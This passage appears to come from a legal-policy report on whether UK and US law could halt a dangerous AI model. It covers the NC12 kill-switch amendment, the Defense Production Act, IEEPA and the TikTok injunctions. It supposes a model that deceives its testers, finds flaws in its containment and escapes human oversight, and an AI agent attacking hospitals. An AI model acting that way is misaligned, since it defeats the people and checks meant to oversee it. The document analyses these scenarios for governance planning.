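Sobel's remedy was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced in November 2025 to update the network security rules. He drew it up with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

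Under the amendment, regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in an AI emergency. Ministers could already include such an order in emergency regulations, but this power would exist before the crisis, and the amendment puts no time limit on a shutdown. Parliament would also have less control. The minister would have to report to it within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but unlike emergency regulations, the shutdown would not lapse if Parliament failed to approve it.

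**The duty to prepare.** Operators of data centres that train, deploy or run AI would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires. The regulations would also have to provide for a secure channel to the minister, regular exercises, and steps to complete before a data centre restarts. This duty is the most valuable part of NC12 because ministers can make emergency regulations only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, which is too late to install equipment or rehearse. In the deployment case, officials would at least know whom to contact and could expect a response.

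Under NC12, anyone who fails to meet the regulations' requirements for data centre operators would commit an offence. The requirements it lists are about preparation, and it creates no separate offence of ignoring the shutdown order, which seems to be an oversight. Ministers could probably fix this by adding a requirement to obey the order, since the list is open-ended. NC12 also sets no penalty, so it is impossible to tell from its text whether a company would face a harsher penalty than under emergency regulations.

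Under NC12, officials could close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to. Emergency regulations can already authorise officials to enter a building and seize machines. But NC12's power to close premises depends on the offence, not on an emergency. A minister facing the training case might therefore close the data centre because the cloud provider had skipped its shutdown exercises. A court would probably call this an improper use of the power, and the minister could not use this reason against a provider that had done the exercises.

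After stepping in, the minister would have to give written reasons and tell the company that it can apply to the High Court. The judge could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. These powers go further than ordinary judicial review. For example, a judge could narrow the shutdown of a whole building to one tenant's machines. But NC12 provides this route only when officials have stepped in, so a company challenging the original order would still need judicial review. NC12 also does not settle whether the machines stay off while the court decides.

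Planning and licensing authorities would have to take account of guidance on helping data centres comply. Every six months the Secretary of State would report to Parliament on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that can escape human oversight. General emergency law has no equivalent. The reports could matter in court, because a minister who had already warned Parliament about models that deceive their testers would find it easier to justify acting against one.

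### Why the trigger may miss the training case

All of these powers depend on how NC12 defines an emergency. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- one or more "relevant network and information systems" have suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

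The deployment case mostly fits, because essential services are already failing and the minister would not have to prove which site is driving the attack. The threshold is still higher than in the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires only a threat of serious damage.

The training case may succeed even though nobody has broken into anything, because the Bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that "enables" unauthorised access to a system (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). A minister could argue that a model that has found flaws in its containment software has already compromised the data centre's network.

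The words "used or deployed" are a bigger obstacle. NC12 defines them as "made available" to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. A model in training with no outside users meets neither test. NC12 would require shutdown equipment in the data centre where such a model is trained, but the minister could not lawfully use it against the model until the developer released the model.

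The same words could make the deployment case harder for the minister. The modified copy in the colocation building may serve only the licensee. The minister could easily shut down the original model, but might then have to argue that the licensee's private copy is the same system.

Better drafting could solve most of these problems. The phrase "used or deployed" could be amended to include training, and the trigger could cover a threatened compromise as well as an actual one. With the wider trigger, Sobel's supporters would have to answer Frazier's objection that ministers could act on a forecast, an objection the present wording largely avoids.

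Sobel has also introduced a bill aimed directly at training. The bill, set out in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. Under a standing ban, ministers would not have to prove an emergency. Somebody would still have to decide whether the model counts as superintelligence, and a model that can deceive its testers might fall well short of that threshold. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

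### The Lords amendment and the government's reply

The Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June 2026, and the Bill reached the Lords later that month. By early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a similar power there. He called it a "vital safety net" that could "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. It would also let the government shut down data centres in a national security threat, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. NC12 applies only after a compromise, so a clause that allowed action before one, as Clement-Jones described, would come closer to covering the training case.

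It was unclear whether the Bill covered AI models at all. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to test whether the Bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI, including agents and large language models.

The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the kill switch. A spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and the BBC's judgement that the proposal was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access "will do little to protect you" from superintelligence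 built in the United States.

This reply addresses whether a halt would work, but not whether ministers could lawfully order one. It is strong when a foreign company trains and runs its model abroad, but much weaker when the chips are in Britain, as they may be in the training case and are at two of the three sites in the deployment case. A halt could also be worth ordering without solving the problem worldwide, since stopping the two British sites might keep the next group of hospitals open.

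### The powers the government wanted instead

The government rejected a kill switch but was widening other powers in the same Bill. Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State direct regulated companies to deal with national security risks connected with their network and information systems. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill extends regulation to operators of data centres above a certain size, even if they are established abroad. Government amendments published in September would let the Secretary of State also direct other firms that carry on essential activities or supply the goods and services those activities depend on.

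Clause 43 could be more useful than NC12 in the training case. It would target the cloud provider, and it does not seem to matter whether the model has any users. The minister would have to persuade a court that the danger was sufficiently connected with the provider's own systems. Flaws in the software that contains the model would be good evidence of this connection.

A further government amendment would let ministers order companies to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services, even if the supplier is abroad. This power resembles the one ministers used to order Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks. In the deployment case, ministers could order a utility that used the dangerous model to disconnect it. But the order would bind the utility and not the developer, so the model would keep running for everyone else.

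The September amendments would also let ministers, in urgent cases, bring new types of company within these powers before Parliament votes. The regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. Either a Secretary of State or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, traditionally the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, could give directions. An order about a supplier must allow a "reasonable period" for each step it requires, and in a 12-hour emergency the company might well dispute what is reasonable.

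On 19 October the government tabled a clause specifically on AI. It is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed rules and consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, backed by sanctions. In Smith's reading, a foreign developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the Bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

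Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and already gets some of them late. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. This is a stronger objection to routine inspection than to a power that ministers might use once in a decade. Nothing Smith describes amounts to a halt order, but the testing power could still help in the training case, because ministers could get their own evidence instead of relying on a leak.

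Smith expected the main debate on this clause on 26 October, during the last stage at which substantive amendments could be made. ComplianceHub (2026) had forecast that the Bill would become law in late 2026 but have little practical effect until around 2028, after ministers had consulted and made the detailed regulations. A minister who faced either test case in December 2026 would almost certainly have to rely on the older laws.

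## The United States Defense Production Act

American officials who wanted to stop an AI model would also have to rely on older laws. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards military needs. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and in February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to get Anthropic's models on the Pentagon's terms. Neither man was trying to stop a model. The main legal question for a halt order is whether the power to compel production includes the power to forbid it.

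### What the Act lets a president do

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. Some go much further than others, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. A priority order puts the government at the front of a company's queue, and procurement officials use such orders regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract if he finds it capable of doing the work. The broadest power is allocation, which lets him decide who gets a company's goods, services or facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

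The Act probably covers private compute. Under its definitions, chips are materials, a data centre is a facility, and renting out computing power is very probably a service. The definition of facilities excludes farms, churches and private homes, but nothing resembling a data centre.

The president can use the Act for national defence without first declaring an emergency. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) traces the additions, including energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact on national security", which includes economic security and public health. Hospital systems and electricity grids should qualify.

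The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents a finding of scarcity as a further condition for any use of Title I. The president must find that a material is "scarce and critical", and that the country cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The statute seems to require these findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The government could therefore argue that a halt order covering one cloud provider's chips does not control general distribution, so it needs no finding that chips are scarce.

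An order under the Act might need approval from several officials. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services, which would include computing. Another department, probably Homeland Security, must first certify that the work supports national defence, and the president must approve any scarcity finding. Officials could complete these steps in 48 hours if the papers were already prepared. The president can also speed up the process by intervening personally, as Trump did in March 2020 when he had General Motors make ventilators.

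The penalties for breaching a Title I order are light. A wilful breach carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, although a general sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000. As in Britain, a court order is the more useful threat. The Act lets the government ask a judge to restrain anyone who has broken it or is about to, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt of court.

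### A law with days left to run

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and, in the annual defence bill in December 2025, to 30 September 2026. On 1 September 2026 Congress passed a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to 11 December and changed nothing else in the Act. The president signed it the next day, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The Act was therefore in force in the first week of December 2026, but close to lapsing again.

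A lapse would remove the powers that a halt order needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that never expire, and the priority and allocation powers are not among them. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts, but they can arguably still place priority orders under earlier contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A government that expected to need computing power in an AI emergency could therefore prepare for a lapse by signing a standing priority contract with each large cloud provider.

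### Executive Order 14110 and the power to demand information

Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and property, and obtain other information from any person. Biden's lawyers relied on it for section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which made developers report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights.

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that this use of the Act was unlawful. Section 705 allows only demands for information that are necessary or appropriate to the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, or that support studies of industry's capacity to meet defence needs. The information must therefore serve the Act's purpose, which Mehra takes to be making sure that critical goods and services are available. The order's stated aims included reducing fraud, discrimination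 and job losses, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Mehra sees no clear connection between those aims and national defence. Earlier presidents had mostly used the Act to deal with shortages and other tangible needs, whereas AI was "not in short supply". The reports seemed to her to be groundwork for future regulation.

This criticism is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. That section covered models that could pose serious risks to national security, economic security or public health, the same interests named in the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. It also presented the reports as a way to keep safe and reliable AI available for national defence. No court decided whether these links were enough to justify using the Act, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

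In the training case, officials who had only an employee's leaked test results could use section 705 to demand the full results and inspect the data centre. They would have a better legal argument than Biden had, because they would be deciding whether to issue a particular Title I order. But if Title I cannot stop a training run, a developer could object that the inspection has nothing to do with administering the Act.

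Mehra also argues that a lawful AI order would need a concrete link to national defence, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures that meet a tangible defence need. These requirements draw partly on an appeals court's ruling about a similar statute. The deployment case easily meets the first two. The training case involves a specific model, specific test results and a deadline, so it is far less speculative than the "societal harms" Mehra objects to. The third requirement is difficult to meet in both cases, because it is hard to describe an idle data centre as something the armed forces or the emergency services need.

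### Whether a power to allocate includes a power to forbid

The first argument against using the Act for a halt order is that Title I only lets the president prioritise, require and allocate. Each of these powers directs goods or services to somebody who needs them, whereas a halt order would leave the chips with nobody. Past practice mostly supports this reading. In April 2020, for example, Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic. A 1988 amendment to the Act also lets the president "prohibit" foreign takeovers that threaten national security. A developer would argue that Congress would have used the same word in Title I if it had wanted presidents to be able to prohibit production too.

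The best reply is that giving a scarce resource to one user means refusing it to another. During the Korean War, officials applying the Act banned the use of copper in long lists of civilian products and stopped the construction of new places of amusement. Title I was modelled on a Second World War statute that went further. In October 1942 the War Production Board used that statute to close most of the country's gold mines so that the miners and their equipment could be used to produce copper and other metals.

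The Commerce Department's current rules also help the government. Under them, an allocation order can require a company to stop making an item or using particular materials or facilities. But the same rules reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders would not work or would cause severe disruption, and they call for officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order against one developer's training run is hard to reconcile with those limits. The rules may also carry less weight in court than they used to. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, an article in a National Defense University journal, points out that since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to a department's reasonable reading of a statute. It is an open question whether the Commerce Department has read the Defense Production Act correctly.

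In all of these examples, officials wanted the copper, the building materials or the miners for something else, and that seems to be the key point. Taking chips away from a training run looks like ordinary allocation if the government has a real defence use for them, but if it only wants them switched off, it is asking a court to accept something new.

### Orders the government could try

| Order | Recipient | Best support | Untested step |
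|---|---|---|---|
| Supply all the chips in the data centre to a government cyber-defence project | Cloud provider | Priority orders are routine, and the provider already sells this service | Whether the government may buy capacity partly to deprive another customer of it |
| Stop using the chips for a named training run or model | Cloud provider | The Korean War bans and the Commerce Department's rules | Whether an allocation order may leave the chips idle |
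| Offer the model only to approved users | Developer and licensee | The words "upon such conditions" | Whether a president can allocate a service to almost nobody |
| Keep the weights in locked storage | Whoever holds them | Officials could attach this as a condition to another order | Whether such a condition is valid on its own |
| Hand over the data centre | Its owner | None since 1953, when Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire | A court would very probably reject it |

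**The training case.** The safest choice is the first order in the table, even though it doesn't mention the training run. The government would buy the data centre's whole capacity for two weeks, and the provider would have to displace the developer. Officials could use the chips to look for the software flaws that the model has been finding, and to help hospitals and utilities fix them. If a hazard is imminent, Commerce Department rules let officials issue an emergency order that the supplier must answer within 12 hours, which leaves time to spare. The provider would also have little reason to resist, because the Act generally protects companies from claims for damages when they break a contract to obey an order. Ward notes that the courts have not settled how far this protection goes.

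The developer would call the purchase a pretext. The Supreme Court rejected an invented justification when it stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The government would need to show that the project was real and required that many chips, since the rules forbid using priority orders to buy more than necessary. A project planned before the crisis would be much more convincing than one devised during it.

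Even a successful order would cover only that data centre. The developer could copy its weights and rent chips from another provider, unless officials also persuaded a court to uphold the condition on the weights. If the developer owned the chips and did not rent them out, it could refuse a priority order, because a default rule excuses companies from supplying "a service not performed". The Commerce Department can override that default, but the government would then be making a company sell something it has never sold.

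In the deployment case, the Act's trigger is easy to meet because its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Priority orders would be very useful for the recovery, since they could send security specialists and replacement equipment to the hospitals first, but they would do less to stop the attack. An allocation order could require the cloud provider to stop running the model. It could also require the colocation company to stop supplying space and power to the licensee, without cutting off the other tenants. Both orders would use allocation to switch something off, which is its least tested use.

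Time is a serious problem here. Once a hazard has occurred, officials can use an emergency priority order to require an answer within six hours, but that is half the time available. They would also have to work out which companies to send orders to. The Act gives them no practical way to command the foreign provider, which already has the weights.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein's analysis, published on 25 February, depends on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding.

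If the government wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale would change and that the Act lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no one Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

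The Pentagon would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets the government require companies to supply things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant this. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making the company express values it rejects.

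The deadline passed without an order under the Act. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so the episode produced no ruling on what the government can do to an AI company under Title I.

The Pentagon's demand was closer to the Act's normal purpose than a halt order would be, because the Pentagon wanted an existing service, for military use, from a company that already sold it to the military. A halt order would deliver nothing, unless officials presented it as a purchase of chips. However, it would require less of the developer, which would not have to build a new product or express anything, although the company might argue that training a model is itself protected speech.

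The two cases also differ in how a threat would work. Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The developer in the training case has already refused to pause and needs to hold out for only 48 hours. A cloud provider, however, might well give in to a similar threat over a training run, since it would lose only some rental income.

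### What the steel seizure case decided

On 8 April 1952, hours before a planned steel strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman feared that a strike would cut off supplies to the troops in Korea. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do this.

Ward treats Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills as a use of the Defense Production Act, and concludes from the case that a president cannot use the Act to break a strike by nationalising steel mills. This seems to be a mistake. The Act did contain a power to requisition property at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it, and relied mainly on the president's constitutional powers instead. The case therefore shows what a president cannot do without a statute,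 and reveals little about the limits of Title I.

*Youngstown* matters for a halt order because judges still use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A priority order for chips falls in the strongest category. Seizing a data centre probably falls in the weakest, because Congress once gave presidents a requisition power under this Act and then let it expire.

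It is less clear whether Congress has authorised allocation orders that leave chips idle. A developer would point to the bill, reported in July 2026, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems, and argue that presidents cannot already have a power Congress is still considering whether to grant. In *Youngstown*, it counted against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes five years earlier. A bill that has not yet had a vote is weaker evidence than a rejected one, and some of its supporters may only want to clarify an existing power.

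The timing of the case is more encouraging for the government. A judge refused to block the seizure the day after Truman's order. Another judge ruled against it on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and the Supreme Court did not rule against Truman until 2 June. By then the government had held the mills for nearly all of the eight weeks since his order, which is far longer than the deadline in either test case.

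### The major questions doctrine and the cost of delay

The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The doctrine requires the government to have clear authorisation from Congress before it uses a power of great economic or political importance. Ward recounts that the Court has applied it to a ban on evictions, workplace rules on COVID-19 vaccination and testing, limits on greenhouse gases, and the cancellation of student debt. In each case Congress had given the agency broad powers, but the Court found the wording too vague for what the agency was trying to do. Rozenshtein adds the February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs.

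Critics complain that the Court has never defined "major". Ward draws a rough threshold of $50 billion from the student debt case but admits that this greatly oversimplifies. A single training run costs far less, but the developer would ask the court to consider the power the government was claiming rather than only the one order. A president who can forbid one training run by allocating its chips can forbid any training run, and could perhaps stop any factory that uses a scarce material in the same way.

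The government has good answers to this. The Act openly lets presidents direct parts of the economy, so a court would have less reason to suspect that officials had found a large power in an obscure clause. The doctrine may also be weaker where national security is involved. Mehra notes that courts give presidents more freedom in foreign affairs, where the Constitution grants presidents powers of their own, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine in national security cases. The national security argument would help the government most in the deployment case, particularly if a foreign state was behind the attack. A judge could easily treat the training case as domestic regulation, because it is a dispute between the American government and an American company over a risk that has not yet materialised.

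The doctrine would hardly affect a priority order for chips, because Congress plainly authorised such orders. It is a much greater threat to an order that simply forbids the training run. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the Pentagon's demands become harder to defend the further they move from priority access to existing products.

Ward, who heads the Pentagon's Industrial Base Division, worries less about losing such cases than about the time they take, because in his view "a mobilization delayed by years of litigation is a failed one." He imagines a crisis with China in early 2027, in which the president orders weapons makers to put new systems ahead of existing orders. The companies sue, and mobilisation stalls. Courts have almost no case law on the Act to help them settle the dispute quickly.

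A long lawsuit is less of a problem for a halt order than for mobilisation. Mobilisation requires companies to do complicated work for months, and a lawsuit gives them a reason to put it off. A halt order only requires the machines to stay off for perhaps two weeks, so if the cloud provider obeys on the first day, a case that lasts for years does the government no harm. The main risk to the government is a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that a judge can issue before hearing the full case. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and seek one immediately, and noted that courts can sometimes grant them within days. In the training case, a developer that won one on the second day could be using its chips again before the government had finished checking the test results.

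Ward proposes a simple remedy in which the Pentagon would tell Congress, as specifically as it can, what it might need to do under the Act, and Congress would rewrite any wording too vague to support those plans. One sentence confirming that officials may direct chips or data-centre capacity away from a dangerous use would settle most of the argument about halt orders.

The main reform bill does not contain one in its changes to the priority and allocation powers, as the Congressional Research Service describes them. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president facing either test case would therefore probably have to declare a national emergency first. The bill had no companion in the Senate by mid-August. A draft amendment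 submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. A halt order would not need to last nearly that long at first, but the limit could matter if the model was still dangerous a year later.

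## United States national-emergency, sanctions, communications and disaster laws

A president who could not rely on the Defense Production Act might declare a national emergency instead. Its effect would depend on other statutes. The two most relevant to AI are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, and section 706 of the Communications Act. Federal disaster relief falls under a separate law, the Stafford Act, which has its own declarations.

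### What a declaration of national emergency does

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit emergency powers, some of which presidents had kept in force for decades. The Act, codified in the US Code as *National Emergencies*, lets a president declare an emergency for the purposes of other Acts that grant "any special or extraordinary power". It does not define an emergency and grants no power over companies or property.

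Under section 1631 (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*), the president must also name the laws he intends to use before officials can use any emergency power. In either test case, he could sign a declaration within the hour, but a halt order that cited only the National Emergencies Act would have no legal basis. His lawyers would have to find a suitable power among the hundred or more that Congress has tied to such declarations.

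A declaration is hard to end once made. It lapses after a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely, and Congress can end it only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis over four decades ago. An American president with a valid power could therefore keep a dangerous model stopped for years, while a British minister would struggle to do so beyond a few months. This supports Frazier's worry about emergency powers becoming normal.

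### The foreign links that IEEPA requires

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA, 1977) is by far the strongest of the laws that a national-emergency declaration makes available. It applies only to threats whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and an order under it must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

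If both conditions are met, the president can "prevent or prohibit" the property's use or transfer, which could mean switching off chips or banning the copying of model weights. He can also block property while officials investigate, which would help in the deployment case, where nobody yet knows which site is driving the attack.

A deliberate breach of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year in prison under the Defense Production Act and three months under British emergency regulations. IEEPA also protects anyone who obeys an order from being sued for doing so, and lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private. Banks and large cloud providers already have staff who check for sanctions every day, so a cloud provider would probably obey an order within hours.

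In the training case, a foreign interest in property may be fairly easy to find. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI, and foreign banks finance data centres. In 2002 an appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. But American law generally treats a company's property as its own and not its shareholders', so a foreign bank's legal claim on the chips would be better evidence of a foreign interest than a foreign investor's small stake in the developer.

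The foreign threat is harder to establish, because an American company is training the model in an American data centre and the danger comes from the model itself. The government could point to foreign spies. IEEPA is much better suited to a second emergency that Wasil and colleagues examine, in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system. An order to secure the weights would plainly address a risk of theft. An order to stop training would address it less directly, and the Act forbids using its powers "for any other purpose". In May 2025 the trade court that first ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs held that an order must be directly linked to the threat it is meant to deal with. A developer would say that the real purpose of an order to stop training was to prevent the model from doing its own research, and a court would probably agree.

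In the deployment case, the foreign provider clearly has an interest in its licence and its copy of the weights. The president could forbid the American developer to supply it with updates or support. He could also freeze the provider's American property and cut it off from American banks, cloud services and chips. No official could enter the foreign data centre, but a provider with a large American business might switch the model off to protect that business. These powers offer more leverage over the foreign site than the British laws or the Defense Production Act do, although they might not work within 12 hours.

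The licensee in the colocation building is harder to deal with if it is an American firm with American customers. The emergency President Obama declared in 2015 covers serious cyber-attacks from abroad and lets officials freeze the attackers' property. In June 2025, however, President Trump limited those sanctions to foreign persons. He could widen them again, but he could not remove the Act's requirement of a foreign interest. If the agent were acting without human direction, there might be no foreign attacker whose property he could freeze.

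Officials have tried to use IEEPA to regulate AI computing, but only for foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyber-attacks.

### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

IEEPA also has exemptions. The president cannot use it to "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the second exemption in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, and extended it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. These exemptions were central when Trump tried to ban two Chinese apps.

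On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, the owner of the video app TikTok, and with WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The department published its lists of prohibited transactions on 18 September.

| Date in 2020 | Court | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Federal court in San Francisco | Blocked the WeChat ban the day before it was due to start | Serious questions under the First Amendment |
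| 27 September | Federal court in Washington, DC | Blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores, hours before it was due to start | IEEPA's exemptions |
| 30 October | Federal court in Pennsylvania | Blocked all five TikTok prohibitions | IEEPA's exemption for informational materials |
| 7 December | Federal court in Washington, DC | Blocked the four remaining TikTok prohibitions | IEEPA's exemptions and a failure to consider alternatives |

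A group of users sued to stop the WeChat ban. Judge Laurel Beeler blocked it, finding that many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app and that the ban restricted more speech than the security concern seemed to justify. The government could, for example, have barred the app from official devices instead. In October an appeals court refused to let the ban take effect while the government appealed.

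In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the government told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that it was prohibiting only dealings between businesses, and that TikTok's users remained free to exchange whatever they liked. Judge Carl Nichols replied in his September ruling that the prohibitions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, and so at least indirectly regulated the films, photographs and news that people shared across borders. The law firm O'Melveny noted that he also found an indirect restriction on personal communications.

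The government warned that this reading would create an area of foreign-controlled technology that presidents could not regulate. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) describes how Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania rejected the same objection. She accepted that a rule with only a slight effect on informational materials might be lawful, but the TikTok ban would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing such materials on the app.

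The December ruling matters most for a halt order. In the second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* opinion (2020), Nichols, of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, blocked a set of prohibitions that included one on providing internet hosting for the app. An order telling a cloud provider to stop hosting an AI model would be very similar. Nichols also found that the Commerce Department had probably broken the law on agency procedure by not considering workable alternatives to a ban, as the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future* explains. The president could partly avoid that objection by signing a halt order himself, since the procedural law binds agencies and not presidents.

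These rulings make it particularly difficult to justify an order halting deployment. A president could cite the model's foreign customers as the foreign interest in property. But those customers use the model to exchange text, images and code across borders, so cutting them off would restrict the export of information. An order that affected only American users would largely avoid the exemption, but it would lack the required foreign interest.

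The government could still try to distinguish the TikTok cases. Nichols stressed that TikTok exists primarily to share protected material, and an agent that breaks into hospital computers is not sharing such material. An order could also disable only the model's ability to act on other computers, without restricting the writing and images it produces. The exemption also does not cover exports that officials restrict under certain export-control laws.

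The exemption is a much smaller obstacle to halting training. If a model has no outside users, it exports nothing, and there are no users to bring lawsuits like those in the WeChat and Pennsylvania cases.

The timing of the 2020 cases is encouraging for a government facing a shorter emergency. TikTok asked for an injunction on 23 September and received one four days later. It had time because the Commerce Department had published its list nine days before the first prohibition took effect, and had postponed the others until November. A halt order that took effect at once could stay in force beyond the 48 hours of the training case even if the developer also won an injunction in four days. A government would have difficulty explaining a similar postponement in a 12-hour emergency, since it would suggest that action was not urgent.

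IEEPA has since worked against software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department, relying on the emergency it had invoked against TikTok, banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its security software in the United States. The ban took effect, and Kaspersky closed its American business. IEEPA was written for threats like a supplier subject to Russian law, and an American AI developer is not that kind of threat.

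TikTok eventually lost under a different law, a 2024 Act of Congress that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in January 2025. The judges who blocked the 2020 ban had mainly considered whether an older law allowed it, and that question no longer arose once Congress had passed a law specifically about TikTok.

### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had used the Act to tax imports from nearly every country. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act, but the Court held that they could not support a power to tax.

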